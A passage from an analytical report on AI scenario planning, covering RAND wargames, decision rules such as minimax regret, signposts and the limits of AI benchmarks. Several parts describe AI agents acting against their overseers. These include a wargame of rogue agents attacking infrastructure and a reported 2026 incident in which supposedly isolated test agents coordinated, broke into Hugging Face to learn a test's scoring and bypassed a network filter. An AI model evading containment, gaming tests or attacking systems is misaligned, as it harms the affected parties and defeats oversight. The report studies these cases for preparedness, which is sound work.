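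Because RAND writes both turns in advance, the players can't alter what happens next. They also all work for the same government, so the only conflicts are between departments or over differences of opinion. This makes the exercise less surprising than Intelligence Rising but easier to repeat, and RAND can compare how different groups respond to the same news.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, unidentified hackers attack vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario that began in spring 2025.

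All four groups got stuck on who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, it was an act of war, and players wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would have to ask for its cooperation in the second if China turned out not to be responsible. Players who have just recommended a show of force learn how hard it is to reverse in a way they wouldn't from reading about the dilemma.

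The groups also wanted to shut down the robots and networks most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

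Only one of the four groups noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they planned to use. All four had recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which depends on working communications. This made the point one of the most important, but ranking findings by how many groups raised them would have put it near the bottom.

RAND has run other scenarios in the same format. In one, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have already reached it and asks for government support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found over six runs that participants' advice depended on two judgements. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it made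 relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Nobody could settle these questions in two hours, but officials who know that the advice depends on them can commission research to help answer them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several countries and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance to detect an outbreak early, which would be just as useful against a natural disease.

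Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, in roughly its first year. At two hours a session, that is about 700 places, or 13 to 14 per run. The programme has since grown quickly, and by July 2026 RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* claimed hundreds of simulations. The three single-scenario studies cover only 20 runs in total.

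In several of RAND's scenarios, players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI quickly, such as a company's claim to have built AGI or an analyst's assessment that an AI launched a cyberattack. Many doubted that the government could do this without help from the AI companies, which employ most of the experts but would have a conflict of interest if they were also asking for public money.

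### The workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The organisers had sent them a background paper describing five scenarios for 2030:

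- AI stalls at roughly its present level and becomes easier to control.
- AI improves but stops short of AGI, and society becomes dependent on it and vulnerable to its failures.
- Two or more rivals have superintelligence that they can control.
- One actor alone has superintelligence that it can control.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main finding in *AI National Security Scenarios* is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing either until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, and that countries start preparing for the cooperation this would require.

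The workshop is weak support for the five-year warning, though preparing for a wide range of futures is sensible. Three of the five scenarios already had superintelligence by 2030, and the organisers chose the set because it illustrated neglected risks. A day discussing those scenarios was likely to end with people saying that governments should prepare for them. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect their views. The meeting's rules also bar anyone from revealing who said what, so readers can't tell whether an intelligence officer and an AI company employee agreed.

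Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their findings as preliminary, but others have repeated the conclusion without that caution. A commentary from the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, says the exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The organisers had written of the possibility of such systems. A reader of the commentary could easily think that 30 insiders had examined the evidence and predicted AGI by 2030, when the date was one of the assumptions they received in advance.

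### Why counting games does not give a probability

It is tempting to count outcomes. If rivals stole the leading model in three-quarters of the games, perhaps the real chance is about 75%. But suppose the rules give each attempt a 30% chance of success and the Chinese team tries once in each of four turns. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

So an organiser who counts thefts will mostly be estimating a number that the designer wrote into the rules, and running more games would only make that estimate more precise.

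The pace of AI is usually the most important assumption of this kind. If the rules bring superintelligence within four turns, no game can end in a plateau, whatever the players do. RAND also tells players in its exercises to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from the changes in the script. This keeps a two-hour session manageable, but it prevents players from discovering how institutions might have adapted before the crisis.

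The players are not a random sample either. RAND looked for people with relevant experience, and also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people its own experts recommended. Officials who think AGI is a distraction were probably less likely to be invited or to attend. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency groups. In one group of 12, nine were junior analysts and only one was a current or former government official. Junior analysts may play a cabinet secretary well, but they have never had to defend such a decision to a president or a parliament. Players may also be bolder than real ministers would be, because their decisions in a game can't cause deaths or lose them an election.

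Even with perfect players and rules, a few runs would show little about how often an event would happen. If something happened in all four runs of a scenario, and the runs were independent, its true rate could still be as low as 47%, since an event with that rate would occur four times in a row about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The runs also aren't fully independent, because the same team wrote the briefings, led the discussions and took the notes.

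Changing one feature between games gives better evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest letting future groups identify an attacker quickly, to see whether that helps. The test would need many runs. If all four groups without that ability recommended military action and only one of four groups with it did, chance alone would produce such a gap about 7% of the time. An organiser with hundreds of sessions could assign groups at random and learn something reliable about how similar players behave in a similar game.

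### Finding the missing plan

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness, a defence that doesn't depend on how likely the scenarios are. A single run can be enough for that aim. If a dozen experienced people ask who can order a company to switch off its delivery robots and nobody knows, somebody should find out, whether or not a robot insurgency is likely. The answer would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack.

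Someone still has to check the list, because the players, two-thirds of whom are analysts, may well not have heard of a plan that already exists. RAND's notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so part of the list reflects their interpretation.

The list of needs can also become a wish list. The Robot Insurgency players wanted seven kinds of capability and five sets of plans, without having to pay for any of them. They called some responses "no-regret" because these would be useful whoever was behind the attack. But isolating a suspect data centre could cut off a hospital that relies on it, and that harm would be needless if the suspicion proved wrong. An organiser could improve the exercise by giving players a budget and making them choose.

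COVID-19 has already tested this argument for exercises. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services led Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which an imaginary flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. It revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and shortages of money and medical supplies. COVID-19 arrived within months. States competed with one another for masks and ventilators, and in March 2020 the government moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The organisers had found real weaknesses, but there was too little time, and probably too little will, to fix them.

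Britain had more time to act on its own flu exercise, Cygnus, which took place in October 2016 and found that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic. It had still not fully carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later. The exercise had also focused on flu, so it gave little practice in the mass testing and contact tracing needed for a coronavirus. An AI exercise can go wrong in the same way if officials rehearse one vivid crisis and then prepare only for that.

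RAND has proposed a next step that would address part of this problem: future exercises may give players a finished plan to criticise. A plan that confuses officials in a calm exercise would probably fail in a real emergency, and its drafters could revise it soon after the exercise.

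## Testing a decision against several futures

RAND's idea of giving players a finished plan to criticise also works without players. An official can ask how a plan would turn out in each of several scenarios. Planners call this a stress test, or wind-tunnelling, after the way engineers test model aircraft.

### The questions to ask of a plan

GO-Science advises policy teams to test a proposal against all five of its 2026 scenarios. For each scenario, the teams ask what would help or hinder the proposal, who would gain or lose from it, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it workable. They also separate the changes they can make themselves from those that depend on persuading someone else.

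Teams can then add shocks, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops, or an unexpected event. For example, a scheme that retrains office workers replaced by AI could fail because employers don't recognise its certificates. Care homes that had hired most of its graduates could stop recruiting. Or a court could rule that a person must approve every AI loan decision, which would bring back some of the old jobs.

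A test like this gives the team a list of weaknesses. If two plans fail in different scenarios, the list isn't enough to choose between them, and the team also needs to compare the results using at least rough numbers.

### A retraining programme in three futures

The following example is invented, including all the figures. A labour ministry is considering a programme for workers displaced by AI. It can fund the whole programme now, run a pilot that expands automatically if some agreed measure of job losses passes a set level, or wait. The table gives the net benefit to the public by 2030, in units of £100 million, depending on how AI develops:

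| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding now | −4 | 6 | 8 |
| Pilot with a trigger | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | −5 | −10 |

If progress slows, few people lose their jobs, and the full programme spends £400 million on courses that hardly anyone needs. If progress continues or accelerates, the full programme helps people as soon as they lose their jobs. The pilot reaches some of them late, and waiting leaves many out of work for years.

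No option is best in all three scenarios, so the ministry needs a rule for choosing. One possibility is to look at regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario:

regret = best payoff in the scenario − payoff of the chosen option

The best payoffs are 0, 6 and 8. If progress accelerates, the pilot therefore has a regret of 8 − 5 = 3. The full set is:

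| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding now | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pilot with a trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 11 | 18 | 18 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Here that is the pilot, which comes close to the best option in all three scenarios, though it is not the best in any of them.

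A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose someone adds a crash programme with payoffs of −12, 5 and 10. Its worst regret is 12, so the ministry would never choose it. But it raises the best payoff under accelerated progress from 8 to 10, which raises the pilot's worst regret from 3 to 5. Full funding still has a worst regret of 4, so the ministry would now choose it over the pilot. An official who relies on this rule should therefore check who drew up the list of options.

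### Adding probabilities

The rule also ignores how likely each scenario is. Let p be the probability that progress slows, and split the rest evenly between the other two scenarios. The average payoffs are:

Full funding: −4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 11p

Pilot: −p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 − 5.5p

Wait: −7.5(1 − p) = 7.5p − 7.5

Full funding is best if the probability of slowed progress, p, is below 2.5/5.5, or about 45%. The pilot is best from there to 12/13, or about 92%, and waiting is best only above that.

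The even split has little effect on the 45% threshold. If all the remaining probability goes to continued progress, the pilot overtakes full funding when the probability of slowed progress reaches 40%. If it all goes to accelerated progress, the threshold is 50%. The ministry can therefore choose without settling whether progress will continue or accelerate. The payoffs matter more. If the full programme would lose £800 million under slowed progress instead of £400 million, the 45% threshold falls to 26%.

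The same figures show when a better forecast is worth paying for. At the 45% threshold, the ministry can average a payoff of at most 2. If it knew which future was coming, it would average 3.8, so a perfect forecast would be worth about £180 million. If slowed progress were only 5% likely, full funding would be the wrong choice one time in 20, with a payoff 4 lower than the right choice's, so a perfect forecast would be worth only £20 million.

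### The dispute over probabilities

GO-Science places the likelihood of its scenarios outside its scope and considers the uncertainty too deep to resolve by calculation. Hobbs and colleagues leave probabilities out of the OECD scenarios for a similar reason, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions.

Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult. Probabilities that add up to 100% require outcomes that can't happen together, but GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of its scenarios or to move from one to another. A probability for "Slow Burn" would mean little until someone decided which futures were close enough to that scenario to count.

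Germany's appliedAI Institute avoids most of this problem because its futures differ only in how fast AI's capabilities improve over 36 months. Its *Preparing for the Age of AI* gives a 5% chance of a plateau, 50% of progress at the recent pace and 45% of acceleration. The institute looks no further ahead because it thinks projections beyond three years are too uncertain to be useful for decisions. These categories still leave out a moderate slowdown, which would fall between a plateau and the recent pace.

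Forecasters object that without probabilities nobody can weigh costs against benefits or be shown to be wrong. The retraining example supports the first point, because a ministry that chooses the pilot acts as if it put the chance of slowed progress between 45% and 92%, even if nobody states a number. Forecasters are also right about the second. If AI has barely improved by 2029, the institute's 5% will look like a poor forecast, but almost no outcome could count against the OECD's scenarios, which range from a plateau to systems that surpass people.

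People who decline to give probabilities still judge some outcomes more likely than others. GO-Science says AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, and expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier. The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the 2026 scenarios, dropping both of those in which progress slows. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, on the grounds that the real question for the health service was how to deploy and govern it.

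Dropping a scenario has the same effect on a decision as giving it zero probability. Without the slowed scenario, full funding is the best option in both of the ministry's remaining futures, so there is no longer a case for a pilot. The department's choice is more defensible than this suggests, because AI improves considerably even in GO-Science's slower scenarios. But in the kind of future the department set aside, a hospital would lose money if it bought expensive systems that turned out to need constant supervision.

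A ministry can often act without an exact probability. With the institute's figures, full funding has an average payoff of 6.4, compared with 4.2 for the pilot. The pilot would become the better choice only if the chance of a plateau rose from 5% to about 49% and the chance of continued progress fell by the same amount. If every credible estimate of a plateau is well below 49%, the ministry can stop debating the exact figure.

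Sometimes, though, the estimates support different choices, and a ministry has to decide which to trust. The OECD's interviewees mostly expected progress to slow or continue. If the ministry gave those two scenarios 50% each, it would get 1.5 from the pilot and 1.0 from full funding, so it would choose the pilot, although the institute's figures support full funding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of researchers wrote for governments, presents the OECD's scenarios without probabilities. For a narrower question, it cites a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Treating the two differently seems sensible, because people can agree on how to measure electricity use much more easily than on what counts as a slowdown in AI progress.

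### Robust decision making

A team that considers only three scenarios can miss the conditions that would make its plan fail. Robust decision making uses a computer to search for those conditions. Lempert and Popper trace the method to RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was studying how planners could learn from models they knew to be imperfect. The three set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), using sustainable development as the example.

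Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas a conventional analysis starts with the most likely future and looks for the best policy in it. The team lists its goals, its options and the factors it is unsure about, and builds a model that connects them. A computer runs every option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. A classification program then searches the results for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. The team revises the policy to deal with those conditions and repeats the analysis.

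Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the method as a way to use computation to make better decisions instead of better predictions. People still choose between the options at the end. In slides from 2015, Lempert says the computer should help people discuss a problem, not dictate the answer.

For the invented programme, the search can find the combinations of enrolment and job placement at which it breaks even. Suppose the £400 million pays for 40,000 training places, whether or not anyone takes them, and each job gained through the programme is worth £50,000 to the public. The programme then breaks even at 8,000 jobs. One trainee in five has to find work if all the places fill, but four in five have to if only 10,000 people enrol.

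The programme therefore fails when too few trainees find jobs, and this can happen even if AI advances quickly. AI might displace enough office workers to fill all 40,000 places, then automate the jobs they had trained for. The three-scenario table gave full funding its highest payoff under accelerated progress because whoever drew it up assumed that retrained people would find work. In robust decision making, the scenario in which too few do comes at the end of the analysis, as a description of the conditions under which the plan fails.

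The share of runs that fail is not the probability of failure, because it depends on the range of values the analyst chooses to test. If enrolment varies evenly from 0 to 40,000 and the share finding work from 0 to 100%, the programme loses money in 52% of combinations. If the analyst stops at 20,000 enrolments, the figure rises to 77%. These percentages are no better as forecasts than a count of outcomes in a role-play game.

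The team also has to decide how robust a plan must be. Lempert and Popper's standard is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. If the ministry will accept a regret of at most 3, only the pilot qualifies. Raising the limit to 4 would also allow full funding, which does better than the pilot in two of the three scenarios.

The method suits problems for which researchers already have decent models. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a recent example, a study by Mangin and colleagues of British state support for nuclear programmes. The method is harder to apply to AI. Korinek and Suh can calculate wages for an imagined economy, but nobody can reliably calculate how many accountants would enter retraining after a given improvement in AI. Running a model thousands of times won't reveal a factor that the modellers left out.

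### Plans with triggers

Many robust plans change as events unfold. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall while limiting the cost. In a typical design, the government limits emissions but sells extra permits at a fixed price, so companies never pay more than that price and nobody has to know in advance how expensive the cuts will be.

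The ministry's pilot is similar, but its payoffs assume that the trigger works. If slowed progress is 60% likely, the pilot averages 1.2 and full funding 0.4. If the trigger sometimes fails to go off when it should, leaving the ministry as badly off as if it had waited, the pilot loses its advantage once failures exceed one in six. The possibility of failure also raises the pilot's worst regret from 3 to 18, so full funding would now be the better choice even under the minimax regret rule.

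Delay can cause such a failure even when the ministry has chosen a good measure of job losses. The appliedAI Institute says that large public IT projects in Europe often spend 12 to 24 months in procurement. If expanding the pilot takes 18 months and AI's task time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows about 23-fold between the trigger and the first new class. The ministry can shorten the wait by signing contracts and getting parliament to approve the money in advance. That costs something even if progress slows, and the pilot's payoff of −1 should include it.

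appliedAI Institute divides its own proposals into 19 "no-regret" measures and 12 that prepare for continued or accelerated progress. The label is generous. A measure with no regret at all would have to be the best available choice in every future, and in the retraining example even the cautious pilot has some regret in all three. The distinction between the two groups is also weaker than it looks, because the institute gives the two faster projections a combined probability of 95%. Anyone who accepts that figure has little reason to hold back a measure that suits both.

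### Documented uses

GO-Science says that departments across the British government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It gives one detailed example, the health department. Officials there looked at what each chosen scenario would mean for patients, staff and equal access to care. They interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, analysed the transcripts and revised the scenarios. The case study explains this method well but doesn't name any health policy that changed as a result.

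GO-Science wants its 2026 scenarios to become a shared baseline for the whole government. That would stop two departments from planning for incompatible futures without noticing, but any gap in the scenarios would then affect every department's planning.

Another British project used scenarios about AI skills that members of the public had helped to draft. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) describes three-hour online workshops in which 105 employers, employees and AI specialists discussed whether these futures were feasible. Participants wanted more training but were unsure who should provide it, whereas the invented ministry's payoff table is based on the assumption that someone has solved this problem. The government's technology department supported the research, which was meant to inform later policy work, but according to the report, its findings are not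 government policy. There was a long delay for this field between the end of the work in March 2025 and the report's publication ten months later.

The OECD paper has the clearest international use. The OECD says it contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reproduces all four scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns governments against underestimating new capabilities and against overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical effect. It concludes that contingency planning across several scenarios is "essential".

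This shows that the scenarios reached an influential document, but it isn't independent support for them. Members of the report's writing team had commented on the OECD paper, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the paper. Advice to plan for several futures also falls short of a policy.

The evidence that AI scenarios have changed policy is thin. None of these documents identifies a law, budget or regulation that a government adopted, altered or dropped because of a scenario exercise. The UK's 2023 scenario work informed the Bletchley Park summit, but so did many other sources of advice, and nobody can say which of the summit's results would have been different without the scenarios.

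Foresight on other technologies may have had the same difficulty. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, cite earlier research which found that few technology foresight exercises explicitly connected their findings to policy instruments. Another study they cite found that foresight influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little influence on regulation. Their preprint is a weak source and doesn't even make clear whether it analysed 15 national strategies or 20.

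Stress tests probably influence some decisions without any record of it. Ministers take advice in private, and a bad plan that officials abandon after a test never becomes public. A department could provide better evidence by publishing the plan as it stood before the test, the scenario in which it failed, and the changes that followed.

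## Watching for signs and revising the scenarios

The labour ministry's pilot expands when job losses pass an agreed level, so somebody has to choose that level and monitor job losses. Teams that write scenarios similarly need signposts. A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that would be evidence for one scenario over the others. GO-Science tells users of its 2026 scenarios to ask what they would need to monitor, but it doesn't supply a list.

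A signpost should be specific enough that two officials looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it had happened. "By December 2028, more than half of the adults in a named survey say they avoid AI services" is therefore better than "The public turns against AI." A signpost needs a deadline because otherwise an event that hasn't happened yet can never count against a scenario. Writing the signpost down beforehand stops people from searching the news for whatever suits the scenario they already believe. The event must also be much more likely in one scenario than in another. The release of a model that beats the previous one is a poor signpost, even though it is easy to observe and date, because it would happen in almost any future.

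### How far one event should move a team

Suppose a team has four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and gives each a 25% chance. Its signpost is that by the end of 2027 an AI system can complete, at least 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person a working week. Before the deadline, the team writes down how likely this is in each scenario. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

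new probability = old probability × chance of the event in that scenario / overall chance of the event

The overall chance is 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.95), or about 61%. All these figures are invented:

| Scenario | Before | Chance of the event | After, if it happens | After, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 25% | 0.1 | 4% | 58% |
| Progress slows | 25% | 0.5 | 20% | 32% |
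| Progress continues | 25% | 0.9 | 37% | 6% |
| Progress accelerates | 25% | 0.95 | 39% | 3% |

If the event happens, it nearly rules out the stalled scenario but barely separates continued progress from acceleration, because it was almost certain under both. To tell those two apart, the team needs a different event. If one with a 70% chance under acceleration and a 20% chance under continued progress happened, the odds between them would move from about even to nearly four to one in favor of acceleration.

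The team would learn very little from a second coding test, because a system that does well on one coding test usually does well on the next. If the team treated the second result as independent evidence with the same chances, they would wrongly lower the stalled scenario from 4% to 0.5%.

GO-Science's five scenarios overlap and have no probabilities attached, so officials can't apply this calculation to them directly. They can still apply it to one uncertainty at a time, such as whether freely downloadable models will stay close to the best private ones. Even without starting probabilities, they can ask how many times more likely an event is under one answer than under the other.

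### The turning points of 2025

The first set of UK scenarios included something close to signposts. For each scenario, GO-Science listed "key turning points in 2025", events that had put the world on the path to that version of 2030. The document is dated January 2024, so these turning points were one to two years away.

| Scenario | A turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts supplies from a key chipmaker | It did not |
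| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | Developers built more general agents |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states sell capable, low-priced AI worldwide | Largely right; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival to Western models in January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A major breakthrough in AI architecture ends doubts about further progress | Arguable |
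| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

The "Knife's Edge" entry is arguable because developers did find a powerful new approach, training models to reason step by step before answering. But this is a training method, not a new architecture, and some of the work dates from 2024. Another "Wild West" turning point was the arrival on the dark web of easy-to-use phishing tools built on open-source models. Criminals were already selling a crude one, WormGPT, in mid-2023, and GO-Science didn't specify how much better a tool had to be to count.

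DeepSeek is the clearest success, but it is weak evidence for the "Wild West". Cheap and capable Chinese models would also have fitted "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where open-source developers overtake the large companies. The list was also less useful to people outside government, who first saw this turning point when GO-Science published the set in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's release.

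GO-Science wrote the turning points to make each story plausible, so it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts. But to turn such events into signposts, a team only needs to define each one precisely and estimate how likely it is in the other scenarios.

### What the UK changed, and why

Some of the changes GO-Science made in 2026 correct things the first set had missed. The clearest is the replacement of "AI Disappoints" by "Slow Burn". In the older story, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks, most jobs are unaffected, and investors have moved on to fusion energy and quantum computing. The lowest capability the team considered was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026, GO-Science judged that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields. The first set's floor had been too low, and AI had risen above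 it with four years to spare. (In workshops with 32 members of the public, "AI Disappoints" had been the favourite scenario, because it was the least frightening.)

In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows only after 2028. The financial shock has also moved, from a bust in 2025 to a market correction in 2028. Both changes are reasonable given what happened, but if each revision postpones the slowdown by a few years, the slow scenario can never turn out to be wrong. GO-Science could guard against this by stating that the earlier scenario, "AI Disappoints", failed as written.

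The first set also misjudged which kind of AI would threaten jobs. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies tune narrow systems for particular tasks, and robots and driverless vehicles cause much of the job loss. In its successor, "Transformation Economy", general systems take over work that people can do remotely, while jobs that need physical presence are comparatively safe. A college that planned its courses around the first scenario would have steered students away from some of the jobs that are safer in the second.

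Other changes corrected the team's reasoning and had little to do with new events. GO-Science raised the workforce scenario's adoption score from 3 to 5 because widespread job losses would require many firms to adopt AI, which was equally true in 2023. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, which fixed a similar confusion.

The new favourable scenario, "Augmented Growth", reverses an earlier decision to leave such futures out, so it doesn't mean that officials had become more hopeful. The fall in the "Knife's Edge" safety score from 4 to 1 also doesn't mean that AI had become much more dangerous. According to GO-Science, the older scenarios already covered AI systems with the wrong goals, and the new "Take-Off" scenario defines the problem more clearly. Renaming one uncertainty from "safety" to "security" is mostly a change of wording.

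Merging two dangerous futures into "Take-Off" obscures a difference between them. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents pirate software and seize other people's computing resources because they put the task ahead of any damage they cause. The system in "Take-Off" hides its aims and works to escape control. A government worried about the first problem would limit what agents can reach, while one worried about the second would also need tests that can detect deception. "Open Frontier" keeps part of the older story, with rogue systems that coordinate large numbers of copies and evade shutdown, but no scenario is now devoted to it.

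GO-Science published a table of the main changes with its reasons, which is what allows anyone to sort them in this way.

### How signposts wear out

A signpost can also stop working before its date arrives. METR's time horizon was the obvious choice, but METR can only measure what its tasks cover. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, few failures remain to show where its limit lies. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

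The error ranges had become very wide by then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page based on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that range is more than 11 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. A team whose signpost was "a 24-hour horizon by the end of February 2026" could not have told whether it had been reached.

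METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results were also becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. At the same doubling time, a 20% cut delays the crossing of any threshold by about six weeks. (Even the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly above the plateau in the OECD's stalled scenario.)

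New tasks had caused a larger shift in January. By METR's figures, the new tasks widened the measured gap between GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4 by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although none of the models had changed. A team should record which version of a test its signpost refers to and decide in advance what to do if the tester replaces that version.

The measurements can also stop. METR cautions that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, four months before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

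SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for AI to fix, failed in another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a system that hadn't memorised answers could score no more than about 84%, and a higher score would suggest memorisation. AI 2027 had forecast 85% for mid-2025.

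For the fastest scenarios, the most useful signpost would be how much AI research AI does by itself, but developers hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures rest on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, which no outsider has audited. More generous ratings would raise the figure even if the AI had not improved. An auditor could check for this fairly easily by rating a random sample of work from both months without being told which month each piece came from.

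Governments can depend less on developers by testing AI themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading systems. The length of cybersecurity task that AI could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimates that this length doubles in about eight months at most. These results are more independent than a company's own, but the task lengths are experts' estimates, and outsiders can't check the riskiest tests because AISI keeps their details secret to prevent misuse.

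### The 2026 scenarios and the months that followed

GO-Science published its new set of scenarios in June 2026, and within weeks an incident seriously tested the ones about security. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

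The closest match is "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the scenario that GO-Science had just merged into another. In both the scenario and the real case, agents broke into someone else's systems while pursuing a task. In the 2023 scenario, this happened in the late 2020s and open-source developers were responsible, whereas the real agents belonged to a leading company that was testing them.

The break-in counts somewhat against the 2026 scenario "Slow Burn", where agents surprise people by deleting emails and the fallout is limited. It fits three other 2026 scenarios. In "Open Frontier", AI systems sometimes attack on their own after their operators lose control. In "Augmented Growth", developers and governments improve safety only after dangerous incidents. The break-in also fits "Take-Off", although METR's account doesn't establish that the agents had any lasting hidden goal. The attack alone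 is not enough to choose between these three.

It also shows the limits of a fixed list of signposts: someone still has to scan for events that aren't on it. AISI had found that AI systems' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that some systems could deliberately underperform in tests when prompted to. It had no evidence of any system attempting either spontaneously, so the first unprompted attempt would be a sensible signpost for "Take-Off". But METR's main findings included neither behaviour, and an official watching only for those two would have missed the most important incident of the summer.

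The response to the attack is more informative than the attack itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a delay to its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the broader pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

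These decisions fit "Augmented Growth" better than "Take-Off", where competition leads people to dismiss warnings. But the evidence is modest, because incidents in "Take-Off" look isolated and repairs look effective, so a short pause followed by a confident restart would fit that scenario too. The September incident also suggests that the August repairs were incomplete. A two-week pause hardly alters the path of AI capability. At a doubling time of 131 days, it would leave the time horizon about 7% shorter than it would be without the pause.

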